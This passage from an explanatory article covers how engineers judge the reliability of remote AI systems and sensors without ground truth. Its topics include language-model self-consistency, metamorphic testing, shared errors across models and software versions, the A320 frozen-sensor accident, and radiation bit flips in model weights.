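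This check can miss an error that the measurements share. Suppose a shift in the stereo cameras makes every distance come out 10% too short. The model places the rock at 9 metres and then at 7.2, a difference of 1.8 metres. If the rover counts wheel turns on firm ground, it records 2 metres of driving and the mismatch is visible. But if it measures its movement with the same cameras, it may also record 1.8 metres, and the three wrong numbers agree. A wrong timestamp can also make good measurements appear to conflict, as happened on a 2021 flight of the Mars helicopter Ingenuity.

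### Changing the input in a known way

Engineers can look for contradictions by changing an input when they know how the output should change. T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed this method, called *metamorphic testing*, in 1998 for software that has no *test oracle*, meaning no practical way to tell whether an output is right. For example, it may be hard to confirm that a route planner has found the shortest way from A to B through thousands of two-way roads, but the shortest way from B to A must be the same length. If the planner gives 43.7 km in one direction and 45.1 km in the other, at least one answer is wrong.

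Engineers can test a rover's terrain model by flipping an image from left to right and running the model on both versions. The map of safe and unsafe ground should flip too, so if a patch is unsafe in one map and safe in the other, one of the maps is wrong. The rover can run this test on any image it takes, even if nobody has labelled the terrain.

Engineers have to be right about how a change should affect the model's answer. Darkening an image slightly should not affect the answer, but darkening it until a rock disappears may reasonably change it. A model that rates everything safe would pass the flipping and darkening tests. To catch it, engineers need a change that should alter the answer, such as adding a large boulder to a picture of flat ground. None of these tests can detect concept shift, because the model will make the same mistake on the original image and the flipped one.

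### The July 2026 audit

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, examined how often repeated answers to hard questions are right. For a graduate computer science course, 53 participants had put questions to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions, mini and nano. Each model answered each question 50 times, and Ding analysed the 265,000 answers to 394 questions. Some questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. The others came from AIME, a mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

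Each participant compared two setups on the same questions: nano versus mini, mini with versus without an instruction to reason step by step, or mini versus the full-size model. The table shows the results for the science questions. It gives mini's results as ranges because mini appeared in all three comparisons.

| Model | Average self-consistency | Majority answer right | Cases with at least 80% agreement | Majority wrong in those cases |
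|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 76% | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 80–83% | 51–52% | 59–67% | 36–43% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, step by step | 79% | 58% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 48% | 77% | 48% |

The full-size model agreed with itself most, but its majority answers were no more accurate than mini's. When at least 80% of its answers matched, the majority was right 52% of the time, compared with about 35% in the remaining cases, judging from the table. Agreement was therefore somewhat informative. For mini reasoning step by step, the figures were 72% and about 38%. An operator who accepted every answer with at least 80% agreement would have accepted many wrong ones from either model.

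Ding also calculated the rank correlation between self-consistency and whether the majority answer was right. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match in ranking, and 0 would mean no relation. The correlations were 0.20 to 0.38 on the science questions and 0.31 to 0.59 on the mathematics questions. One likely reason for the difference is that a model without a good method will often repeat an answer by chance when a science question has four options, but rarely when a mathematics question has 1,000 possible answers.

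The same errors recurred for different people using different prompts. For 28% of the science questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong (at least 80% of its answers agreed and at most 30% were right) for every participant who tested it. Ding notes that a few questions seem ambiguous or seem to have the wrong listed answer, so some of these errors may not be the model's.

Nobody recorded the exact model versions, so Ding repeated part of the test with fixed versions on 48 science questions. GPT-4.1 and mini each answered 48% correctly, but average self-consistency was 89% for GPT-4.1 and 82% for mini. Ding suggests that later stages of training may have made GPT-4.1's answers more consistent without making them more accurate, but did not test this.

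Ding then ran what amounts to a metamorphic test by shuffling the four options, which should change the letter of the right answer but not its content. Across the original order and two shuffles, mini's majority answer kept the same content on only 35% of 48 questions, and GPT-4.1's did on 56%. Where the content changed, at least one majority answer must have been wrong. Both models also chose option D too rarely, whichever answer was placed there. Part of each model's agreement with itself therefore came from the position of the options, which repeating the questions in their original order would not have revealed.

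Ding also tested three models from another provider, Anthropic, collecting ten answers to each of 48 science questions. When at least 80% of the answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 43% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. Opus was the most self-consistent of the three, but Sonnet was more accurate.

Models from different providers made some of the same errors. GPT-4.1 and Haiku were both wrong on 15 questions and chose the same wrong option on ten of them (67%, compared with 31% expected by chance). GPT-4.1 and Sonnet chose the same wrong option on ten of 14 (71%, compared with 38% expected). GPT-4.1 and Opus did so on six of 12, which could plausibly be chance. All four models were wrong on six of the 46 questions they had in common. These numbers are small, and a wrong answer key could also make several models appear to share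 an error.

Agreement was more useful for deciding when to stop sampling. In a simulation, stopping once the answers reached a consensus used 60% fewer samples on average, with no loss of accuracy. Passing science questions to a larger model when agreement was low worked less well. Its accuracy was at most 36%, compared with 40% from using mini for every question.

### How well agreement ranks answers

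The GPT-4.1 models date from April 2025, and apart from the small check on Claude, Ding did not test models trained to reason at length before answering. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) tested three open reasoning models on 17 tasks. It compared self-consistency with the confidence a model states in words, such as "85% sure", and with the average of the two. The table gives the AUROC for each of the three measures, averaged over the models.

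| Signal | Mathematics | Health | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one answer | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Self-consistency, two answers | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Self-consistency, eight answers | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Average of both, two answers | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Average of both, eight answers | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.68 |

Self-consistency ranked right answers above wrong ones more often than chance in every subject. On health questions, though, self-consistency across eight answers was barely better than the confidence the model stated with a single answer. Combining both signals from only two answers worked better than either of those. Needing fewer answers matters on a spacecraft with limited power, because each extra answer requires another long chain of reasoning.

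*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports an alternative that uses even less compute, with one answer and one short follow-up call to the model. It matched or beat ten-answer self-consistency in 23 of 24 comparisons and used a tenth of the compute to generate answers.

A good ranking helps a crew decide which answers to check first, but they cannot use it to work out how many are wrong. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) finds that self-consistency tracked correctness across 36 combinations of models and datasets, but stresses that a self-consistency score is not the probability that an answer is right. Engineers would still have to calibrate the score with labelled examples, like any other confidence score.

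One large medical experiment found little relation between consistency and accuracy. In *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*, Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025) ran three language models 100 times on each of 608 medical cases with each of five prompts. They had accuracy labels only for ChatGPT-4, on 518 questions from the US medical licensing exam. With four of the prompts, its responses were not significantly more repeatable when its diagnosis was right than when it was wrong. With the fifth, which asked it to reason from symptoms, signs and laboratory results, more stable wording was associated with better accuracy.

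Two features of the experiment weaken this evidence against self-consistency. Shyr and colleagues compared the meaning of whole responses, so two long explanations could count as similar even if they ended in different diagnoses. They also took the accuracy labels from an earlier study's responses, not from the 100 new ones. The experiment does show that stable wording is a poor substitute for checking the diagnosis.

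### A medical assistant for crews out of contact

NASA and Google have developed a prototype medical assistant, the Crew Medical Officer Digital Assistant, for crews who can't consult a doctor on Earth in time. *How Google and NASA are testing AI for medical care in space* (Kelly, 2025) describes it as a tool to help the crew member responsible for medical care diagnose and treat symptoms.

Nelson, Al and colleagues (2025), in *Objective Structured Clinical Evaluation (OSCE)*, tested a version based on Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta. They used an exam in which medical students treat simulated patients while examiners score them. A volunteer played the crew medical officer, and three physicians, one of them an astronaut, scored the assistant's performance at 88% for an ankle injury, 80% for ear pain and 74% for flank pain, which is pain in the side between the ribs and the hip.

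The Jerusalem Post reported these figures as diagnostic accuracy, but the physicians also assessed the assistant's treatment advice and how promptly it reached decisions, so a score of 74% does not mean it diagnosed flank pain correctly 74% of the time. According to the presentation's abstract, it did better on diagnosis than on treatment and sometimes had trouble with complex cases. Three cases are too few to estimate how often it would be right on a mission, and a single score for each case does not show how much its advice varies.

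Later work has focused on running the assistant offline and using it with medical instruments. Tarre (2026), in *NASA tests offline medical AI assistant for astronauts*, reported in June that NASA was testing a version that needs no link to Earth. According to Red Hat, a software company supporting the project, it runs on a ground-based twin of a computer aboard the International Space Station. Le (2026), in *NASA Human Research Program’s Continue Using of AI Technology*, describes a simulated mission in which the assistant was used with a handheld ultrasound device, but gives no accuracy figures.

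Ejenta, a health technology company, worked on the assistant. Its *Intelligent Systems to Support Crew Health and Performance During Earth-Independent Medical Operations* describes a demonstration with a simulated case of flank pain. The assistant guided a person through collecting the information needed for a diagnosis and then through an ultrasound scan for a kidney stone. Ejenta says NASA does not use the assistant for operational decisions.

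Repeated answers could help a crew even without a scan. Suppose the assistant considers the same case 20 times and suggests a kidney stone 12 times, a strained muscle five times and a kidney infection three times. If the pain has one cause, at least eight of the 20 diagnoses are wrong. The crew would know not to rely on a single answer, and they would know which conditions to try to distinguish with their next tests.

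The crew could also change the case notes in ways that should not matter, such as listing the symptoms in another order or writing a temperature of 38.9 °C as 102 °F. If this changed the diagnosis from an infection to a kidney stone, they would have found a fault that repeating the original notes might not reveal. For a drug dosed by body weight, they could check that the recommended dose is a third larger for an 80 kg patient than for a 60 kg patient, as long as neither dose exceeds the maximum.

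If all 20 answers were "kidney stone", the crew would learn much less. Every answer relies on the same notes, so if nobody recorded that the patient had a fever, none of the 20 can take it into account. An error in the medical literature used to train the model could also affect them all.

An examination adds information that was not in the notes. A thermometer can reveal the fever and a scan may show the stone, although ultrasound can miss small stones, especially if the operator is inexperienced. If an AI model also interprets the scan, the crew has to consider that model's reliability. A doctor can notice that a patient looks much sicker than the notes suggest, or ask about a symptom nobody mentioned. The crew can usually wait for a doctor on Earth to review an ankle injury, but if a stone has blocked an infected kidney, they may have to begin treatment before the doctor replies.

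## What does it show when different methods agree?

Repeated answers from one model can all contain the same mistake, but a method that works differently may not make it. A rover could, for example, check its camera-based terrain model against a sensor that measures how fast the ground cools after sunset, since loose sand cools faster than bedrock. If both methods rate a patch safe, it is more likely to be safe than if only one had rated it. The size of the increase depends on how often the two are wrong about the same patch.

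Suppose the two methods are each wrong on 5% of patches and their errors are independent, so a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more or less likely. Both are wrong on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of patches and both are right on 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%. They therefore agree on 90.5% of patches, and about 0.25/90.5 = 0.28% of those agreed answers are wrong.

*Shared errors*, which two or more methods make together from a common cause, raise that figure. The correlation between the methods' errors is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the methods always err together. If each method has an error rate e and the correlation is ρ, the probability that both are wrong is

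e² + ρe(1 − e).

| Correlation of errors | Methods agree | Both wrong | Agreed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.5% | 0.25% | 0.28% |
| 0.1 | 91.5% | 0.73% | 0.79% |
| 0.5 | 95.3% | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 1 | 100% | 5% | 5% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly triples the error rate of agreed answers, and a correlation of 0.5 makes it ten times as high.

The operator can see how often the methods agree but not how strongly their errors are correlated. Agreement on 95.3% of patches could come from two methods that are each wrong 5% of the time, with a correlation of 0.5 between their errors. It could also come from two independent methods that are each wrong 2.4% of the time, in which case 0.06% of the agreed answers are wrong. If agreement rises during a mission, the methods may have become more accurate or may have started to make the same mistakes.

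With three or more methods or measurements, engineers can sometimes estimate the errors in each. All but one of the techniques for this rely on some assumption about shared errors, and the exception supports only a weaker conclusion.

### Redundant signals in satellite navigation

A satellite navigation receiver measures its distance from each satellite it can pick up, and uses those distances to work out its three coordinates and the error of its own clock. Four satellites give four equations for these four unknowns, so the receiver can nearly always find a position that fits them, even if one signal is faulty.

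With a fifth satellite, the receiver can check for faults. It calculates its position from four of the signals and uses that position to predict the fifth, and a large mismatch means that something is wrong. It still can't identify the faulty signal, because whichever one it leaves out, the other four will agree on a position. With six satellites, it can leave out each signal in turn and test whether the remaining five agree. Only the group without the faulty signal will agree, so the receiver can exclude that signal and keep working.

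This reasoning assumes that only one signal is faulty and that the satellites are well spread across the sky. An attacker who imitates all the satellites at once can send signals that are all consistent with the same false position, and the receiver will find no mismatch.

The receiver's clock is also a source of shared error, since a slow clock distorts every distance by the same amount. This error does no harm because the designers knew about it and made it one of the unknowns to solve for, which they could not have done for a shared error they had not thought of.

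### Three instruments and no reference

*Triple collocation* estimates how noisy each of three data sources is by comparing their measurements of the same things. Meteorologists introduced it in the 1990s for ocean wind speeds from buoys, a satellite radar and a weather model, none of which was accurate enough to serve as ground truth.

Let T be the true value, which nobody knows. The readings are

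x = pT + e, y = qT + f, z = rT + g,

where p, q and r allow each instrument its own scale, and e, f and g are random errors. The *variance* of x, Var(x), measures how much its readings vary, and the *covariance* of x and y, Cov(x,y), measures how much they vary together. If the errors are unrelated to the true value and to one another, the instruments vary together only because T varies:

Cov(x,y) = pq Var(T), Cov(x,z) = pr Var(T), Cov(y,z) = qr Var(T).

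Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves p² Var(T), which is the part of x's variance that comes from the true value. The rest is error, so

Var(e) = Var(x) − Cov(x,y) Cov(x,z) / Cov(y,z).

Every term on the right can be calculated from the readings. Suppose three instruments measure ground temperature in many places. Each instrument's readings have a variance of 10, and every pair of instruments has a covariance of 8. The error variance of x is then 10 − 8 × 8/8 = 2, and by symmetry the other two have the same error variance.

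Now suppose that x and y share part of their error, perhaps because they draw power from the same unstable supply. Each instrument still has a variance of 10 and an error variance of 2, but the shared part adds 1.5 to the covariance of x and y, making it 9.5. The estimated error variance of x falls to 10 − 9.5 × 8/8 = 0.5, as does that of y, while that of z rises to 10 − 8 × 8/9.5 = 3.3. All three instruments are equally accurate, but z, whose errors are independent, now has an estimated error variance more than six times that of the others.

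Engineers often combine instruments by weighting each in inverse proportion to its estimated error variance. With these estimates, x and y would each get 46% of the weight and z only 7%. If the three have the same scale, the combined reading would have an error variance of 1.5, compared with 1.0 for a simple average.

The technique also cannot detect constant errors, because adding three degrees to every reading of x changes neither its variance nor its covariances. Someone has to check for such offsets against a known temperature.

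A similar calculation works for yes-or-no methods. If A₁₂ is the share of cases on which methods 1 and 2 agree, and their errors are independent, then

(1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂) = 2A₁₂ − 1,

where e₁ and e₂ are their error rates. Three methods give three such equations for three unknown rates. If every pair agrees on 90.5% of cases, each method has an error rate of 5%. The equations have a second solution, in which each method is wrong 95% of the time, so somebody needs a reason to rule that out. If the methods are wrong 5% of the time but their errors have a correlation of 0.5, every pair agrees on 95.3% of cases and the equations give an error rate of 2.4%, about half the true figure.

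### An alarm that does not need independence

Disagreement between classifiers sets a minimum on how many errors they have made, even when nobody knows how those errors are related. Suppose two yes-or-no classifiers disagree on 30 of 100 cases. Exactly one of them is wrong in each of those cases, so together they have made at least 30 errors. At least one of them has therefore made 15 or more, so they can't both be right 90% of the time.

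*A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj, 2024) turned this kind of reasoning into a general procedure. The operator sets a requirement, such as that each classifier must be right more than half the time on each class. The software then checks, for every possible split of the cases between the two classes, whether both classifiers could meet the requirement. If no split allows this, at least one classifier must have failed the requirement.

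The procedure can work from totals alone. Suppose two terrain models classify the same 100 patches, and the first marks 80 unsafe while the second marks 10. If the second model found more than half of the unsafe patches, there must be fewer than 20 of them. The first model marked only 20 patches safe, so if it recognised more than half of the safe patches, there must be fewer than 40 of those and more than 60 unsafe ones. The number of unsafe patches can't be both below 20 and above 60, so the alarm goes off. A spacecraft with little bandwidth would need to send home only the two models' unsafe counts for this test.

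If the totals were 60 and 20, the alarm would not go off, because both models could meet the requirement if between 20 and 40 patches were unsafe. Comparing the models patch by patch is more sensitive. If each marks 40 patches unsafe but they have none in common, the totals match even though the models disagree on 80 patches.

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) applies the procedure to two judges of chatbot answers, one of them GPT-4. For each of 25 pairs of answers, the judges chose the better one or called a tie. One judge chose the first answer 5 times, chose the second 10 times and called a tie 10 times, while the other judge's totals were 4, 18 and 3. These totals prove that the two judges could not both be right at least half the time on every kind of verdict. Human experts' votes confirmed this. One judge matched the experts on 25% of the pairs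 where they preferred the first answer, and the other matched them on 14% of the pairs they called ties. The example uses only 25 pairs, chosen for illustration, so it shows that the logic works but not how often such an alarm would be useful.

The alarm is a deduction rather than an estimate, so it has no false positives as long as every case has one right answer, and it remains valid when errors are correlated. But it can't identify the faulty classifier or show that the classifiers are good. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) points out in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* that complete agreement doesn't rule out any evaluation of the classifiers, so two models with the same fault would never trigger the alarm, however often they failed.

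An operator who takes reassurance from agreement has to assume that the methods' errors are at least partly independent. Researchers have tested this assumption several times by comparing methods on problems with known answers.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Engineers have long used redundancy to protect against hardware faults. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* explains that this works because parts that fail through physical wear generally fail independently. The study notes that design mistakes are not necessarily independent, since several copies of a system can share them.

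*N-version programming*, first proposed in 1978, is meant to apply redundancy to design. Several teams write a program from the same specification without consulting one another, and the system uses the majority answer. Some engineers also proposed it as a way to test software without knowing the correct outputs. They would run two versions on many inputs and assume the output was right whenever the two matched.

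Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

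Of the 27 versions, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, including six that never failed. But the versions failed together much more often than independent programs would have, and on some inputs eight of them failed at once. No version failed on as many as 1% of the inputs. Even if all 27 had failed that often, but independently, eight would have failed on the same input in only about one in 5,000 experiments of this size. Ganssle, who writes about embedded software, quotes the experimenters as rejecting independence at the 99% confidence level.

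Knight and Leveson had suspected that people working separately make mistakes in the same places because some parts of a problem are harder than others. When they asked the programmers which parts had given them the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar.

The programmers were students, most with only a few months of work experience, and they all solved one problem in one programming language. The amount of correlation might well differ for professional teams. But the experiment is still a clear counterexample to the claim that separate development guarantees independence.

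The question has become practical again because AI has made programs easier to write. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have started to experiment with generating many versions of a program from one specification. If a single language model writes all the versions, there is even less reason to expect them to fail independently than there is for programs written by 27 students.

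### The same wrong answers from different language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different language models choose the same wrong answer. One dataset covered 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. In a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

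Models can easily agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong options are more tempting than others to anyone. For the operator, agreement on a tempting wrong option is still a shared error, whether the models or the question caused it.

Models from the same developer, or with the same architecture, shared more errors. On the second dataset, a shared developer added about 7 percentage points to the rate of matching errors, and a shared architecture added about 8. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when their developers and architectures differed. An operator who picks the two most accurate models may therefore get two that fail on the same inputs.

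Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the answer key for others, as an operator does when checking a deployed model against a second one. Less accurate models looked better than they were because mistakes they shared with the answer key counted as right, while more accurate models looked worse because their correct answers were marked wrong where the key was mistaken.

### A vote on Colombian law

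If models share errors, a majority vote should gain less than one would expect from the number of voters. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* with 15 models that had no internet access and 305 multiple-choice questions that legal experts had reviewed.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average of the 15 models | 0.746 |
| Majority vote | 0.843 |
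| Best single model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 0.905 |
| At least one model right | 0.984 |

When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help, because the models make the same mistakes.

That conclusion is too strong. The vote was almost 10 points more accurate than the average model, and only four of the 15 did better. Apart from shared errors, the vote also fell short of the best model because it gave every model equal weight, including the weakest, which had an accuracy of 0.577. Comparing the vote with independent models is a fairer way to measure the damage from shared errors. Fifteen independent models that were each right about 75% of the time would produce a correct majority on about 98% of questions, compared with 84% for the actual vote.

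Some of the shared errors came from the questions. Several of the hardest questions were about a specific legal document that none of the models had been given, and adding more models would not have supplied it. Others depended on court rulings more recent than the models' training data. One answer option contradicted itself ("thirty percent (10%)"), which the reviewers had missed.

If the operator had labelled questions, they could have identified the best model beforehand and used it alone. Otherwise, the vote would have been a better choice than picking a model at random.

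### Thirty answers worth fewer than two

Averaging numerical estimates might work better than voting, because an estimate that is too high can cancel one that is too low. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, examined this with 2.5 million answers from 15 open models. The models estimated quantities that are hard to look up, such as how much coffee people drank at a conference. The researchers measured errors in powers of ten, so an estimate of 1,000 for a true value of 100 has an error of 1.

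If the errors of N answers have a correlation ρ across questions, their average is as accurate as that of

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent answers. Two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, so 30 of them were worth 1.10 independent answers. For answers from different models the correlation was 0.59, which makes 30 of them worth 1.65. By the same formula, five are already worth 1.49, and no number of answers, however large, would be worth more than 1.69.

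The errors were correlated because each question led the models to err in the same direction. All 15 tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, though this tendency explained only about a sixth of their shared error. Mistakes in the answer key don't seem to be the main cause either, since removing the doubtful questions made little difference.

Mixing models helped a little. A group of five models with similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than groups of five answers from each model alone. But none of the 4,928 mixtures tested was significantly better than a group of answers from the most accurate model.

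Letting copies of a model see one another's answers was more misleading. After two rounds of revision, the spread of answers within groups of five had shrunk by 93%, but the error they shared was almost unchanged. For most of the models, at least three of the five final answers were identical on at least half of the questions. An operator who saw only the final answers would have found near-unanimous agreement that was almost no evidence of accuracy. Agreement between methods counts as evidence only if they produce their answers separately.

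The models in this experiment had at most 72 billion parameters, and Fortuna and Bertalanič turned off extended reasoning. Stronger models would presumably make smaller errors, but the study doesn't show whether those errors would be less alike.

### Flight 888T

The Airbus A320 that crashed into the Mediterranean near Perpignan on 27 November 2008 had three sensors to measure its *angle of attack*, the angle at which the air meets the wings. If this angle becomes too large, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. The A320 had software to prevent stalls, and XL Airways flight 888T was meant to check such systems before the aircraft went back to its owner, Air New Zealand.

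Three days before the flight, workers had rinsed dust off the fuselage without covering the sensors. David and Sartorius, who worked for the French accident investigation bureau (BEA), describe in *Hands across the sea* (2011) how water got into two of the three sensors. The water froze during the flight, and both sensors stuck at nearly the same angle. *Case Study Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA* (Albright) reproduces the findings of the BEA report, which gives the recorded values as 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, both normal for cruising flight. The monitoring system gave no warning because the two sensors had stopped at about the same time and at about the same value.

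The crew decided to test the stall protection at about 4,000 feet, although Airbus's programme specified 14,000. They slowed the aircraft and waited for the protection to activate, but it didn't because its calculations relied on the two frozen sensors. The third sensor still worked and set off a stall warning when the aircraft was already close to stalling. The captain applied full thrust, but the horizontal stabiliser on the tail had moved to full nose-up while the aircraft slowed, and he lost control. BEA's *Information Sheet I* reports that all seven people on board died.

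The report attributes the accident to several causes, including an improvised test and a crew without the training for it. Still, the effect was the same as a majority vote that overruled the working sensor. In a similar incident on 5 November 2014, two angle-of-attack sensors on an Airbus A321 stuck in flight. According to Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014*, the flight computer disregarded the third sensor's correct reading because it was programmed to treat two similar values as correct. The false readings triggered the stall protection when it wasn't needed, and the software pushed the nose down.

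The A320 did make one comparison that exposed the fault, which comparing three sensors of the same kind had missed. It calculated its weight from the angle of attack and also from its takeoff weight minus the fuel burned. The frozen sensors made only the first figure wrong, and the mismatch triggered a message on a cockpit display to check the weight, but nobody noticed it.

### Is partial independence still worth having?

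Methods don't have to be fully independent to be useful. In the opening example, agreement cuts the error rate from 5% to 2.8% even when the errors have a correlation of 0.5. The vote on Colombian law beat most of its members, and mixing models improved their estimates somewhat.

A second method is also useful when it disagrees with the first. If the two methods' errors have a correlation of 0.5, disagreement exposes 47.5% of the first method's errors, compared with 95% if the errors are independent. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two signal programs and turned the lights red if their results differed. Such a system is safer than one with a single program even if the comparison misses half of the errors, as long as stopping the trains is acceptable.

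But a majority vote doesn't always reduce errors. Suppose three methods are each wrong 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 0.7% of the time. If errors always affect exactly two methods at once, as the ice did on the A320, the majority is wrong 7.5% of the time, which is worse than any single method. The correlation between any two methods is then 0.47. It would also be 0.47 if half of each method's errors were shared by all three and the other half occurred in that method alone, but the majority would then be wrong only 2.5% of the time. So an operator can't calculate the benefit of a vote from the pairwise correlations alone.

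Adding more methods does not remove errors that all of them share. If every method is wrong on the same 2% of patches, a majority vote will be wrong at least 2% of the time, however many methods are used.

The reply is weakest when someone uses agreement to support a claim about reliability. An engineer with two methods that are each wrong 5% of the time might multiply the error rates and report that agreed answers are almost never wrong. If the methods' errors had a correlation of 0.5, that would understate the risk by a factor of about ten. The system would have improved, but the operator would badly overestimate how good it is.

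### Choosing methods that fail differently

Methods that have little in common are more likely to fail differently, but what they share may be hard to see. If two terrain models use the same camera, a scratched lens will affect both. Giving each its own camera solves that problem, but low sun may still blind both cameras. The A320 had three separate sensors, and the rinse reached two of them because they were the same kind and on the same aircraft.

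Methods that rely on different physics give stronger protection. How fast ground cools does not depend on how it looks in a photograph, and fuel consumption does not depend on whether a vane has frozen. For the same reason, matching a rover's images to a map made from orbit can catch errors that build up in the rover's own record of distance driven. Even so, one environmental cause can affect two kinds of measurement. A thin layer of dust could make bedrock both look and cool like loose ground.

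Shared data are easier to overlook. Two terrain models with different designs may have learned from the same labels. If those labels came from slip measurements that depend on visual odometry, an error in the odometry will have caused the same mistake in both models. Checking the models against new slip measurements from the same odometry would not reveal the mistake. Language models have a similar problem because their developers train them on much of the same text.

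Using different developers helps less than one might expect, as the 27 programs showed. A mistake in a shared specification can also end up in every version. Knight and Leveson mention an earlier experiment that tried to avoid this by using three specifications, each in a different specification language. The same person wrote all three, so Knight and Leveson considered them independent only in notation.

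A dissimilar method is often less accurate, but it can still be the better check. Suppose a terrain model is wrong 5% of the time. An operator can pair it with a similar model that is also wrong 5% of the time and whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the first model's, or with a crude heat sensor that is wrong 20% of the time but whose errors are independent of the terrain model's.

| Second method | Methods disagree | Agreed answers that are wrong |
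|---|---|---|
| Similar model, 5% errors, correlation 0.5 | 4.8% | 2.8% |
| Heat sensor, 20% errors, independent | 23% | 1.3% |

The heat sensor halves the error rate of agreed answers, but the rover would have to stop or detour at almost a quarter of all patches. The terrain model would have been right in more than four out of five of those cases. A mission with plenty of time might accept these delays, but one that has to reach shelter before winter might not.

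If engineers have labelled cases, they can measure before departure how often two methods are wrong on the same ones. Among 1,000 patches, two independent methods with error rates of 5% would both be wrong on two or three. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, they would both be wrong on about 26, a difference large enough to see in a test of that size. But the test covers only the causes of error present when it is run. Ice formed in the A320's sensors only after the aircraft had been rinsed and flown into cold air, so an earlier test would have missed that cause.

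## How can a remote system tell that its model is undamaged?

Radiation, like the ice in the A320's sensors, can cause damage after the last test before departure. A terrain model consists largely of *weights*, numbers learned in training that a processor combines with the pixels of each image. If a weight changes, the rover no longer has the model that engineers tested.

Computer memory stores each bit, a 0 or a 1, as an electrical state such as a small charge. A fast particle passing through a chip leaves a trail of charge, which can flip a stored bit or disturb a calculation. *A Case for Application-Aware Space Radiation Tolerance in Orbital Computing* (2024) cites orbital records and ground tests in which particles flipped bits in commercial memory at least hundreds of times a day. Radiation also slowly damages memory, which can leave some memory cells unable to hold their charge.

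Damage to a neural network's memory often doesn't cause a crash that an operator would notice. Most of that memory holds numbers rather than instructions, and almost any pattern of bits is a valid number. The processor keeps computing with the wrong number, and the last layer still produces an answer.

### What one flipped bit can do

Many models store each weight in 32 bits. One bit gives the sign, eight give an exponent (a power of two) and 23 give a fraction that sets the digits. For example, the computer stores 0.2 as 1.6 × 2⁻³. The table shows how flipping a single bit changes that value.

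| Bit flipped | New value |
|---|---|
| Last bit of the fraction | 0.19999999 |
| First bit of the fraction | 0.1375 |
| Sign | −0.2 |
| Last bit of the exponent | 0.4 |
| Second bit of the exponent | about 10⁻²⁰ |
| First bit of the exponent | 6.8 × 10³⁷ |

In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) deliberately flipped bits in a graphics processor (GPU) running language models. A flipped bit produced a huge number, which spread through later calculations and changed the model's output without any error message.

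In tests of six small language models, an average of 78% of single-bit flips made no difference to the output, and the rest either crashed the program or silently changed the text. At most bit positions, a flip caused a silent error about 1% of the time or less. For the first exponent bit, the rate reached 23% to 24% in two of the three model families. Crashes were more common than silent errors at most positions, mainly because many flips led the program to use invalid memory addresses.

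The damage also depends on the original value, as *TreeFI* (2026) found for the numbers passed between a network's layers. For example, the first exponent bit of 3 is 1, so flipping it turns 3 into almost zero. *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019) found that only flips from 0 to 1 badly harmed its image classifiers, because a flip the other way can only make a weight smaller.

Storing weights as small integers limits the error a flipped bit can cause. If an 8-bit integer counts steps of 0.01, it stores 0.2 as 20, and the worst single flip turns that into −1.08. In *From Arithmetic to Logic*, Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026) proved that lower precision makes networks more resistant to flipped bits. They assumed that bits flip independently, but warn that real faults can affect many bits together. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in a GPU's circuits and found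 that most of the resulting bit errors involved more than one bit. Experiments that flip one bit at a time don't cover these multi-bit errors.

### Thirty-nine birds

In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) aimed a proton beam at a small commercial computer running an image classifier. The classifier labeled images chosen at random from a set of ten known images, in blocks of 100. In one block, the first 61 answers were right and the next 39 were all "bird", although none of the ten images showed a bird.

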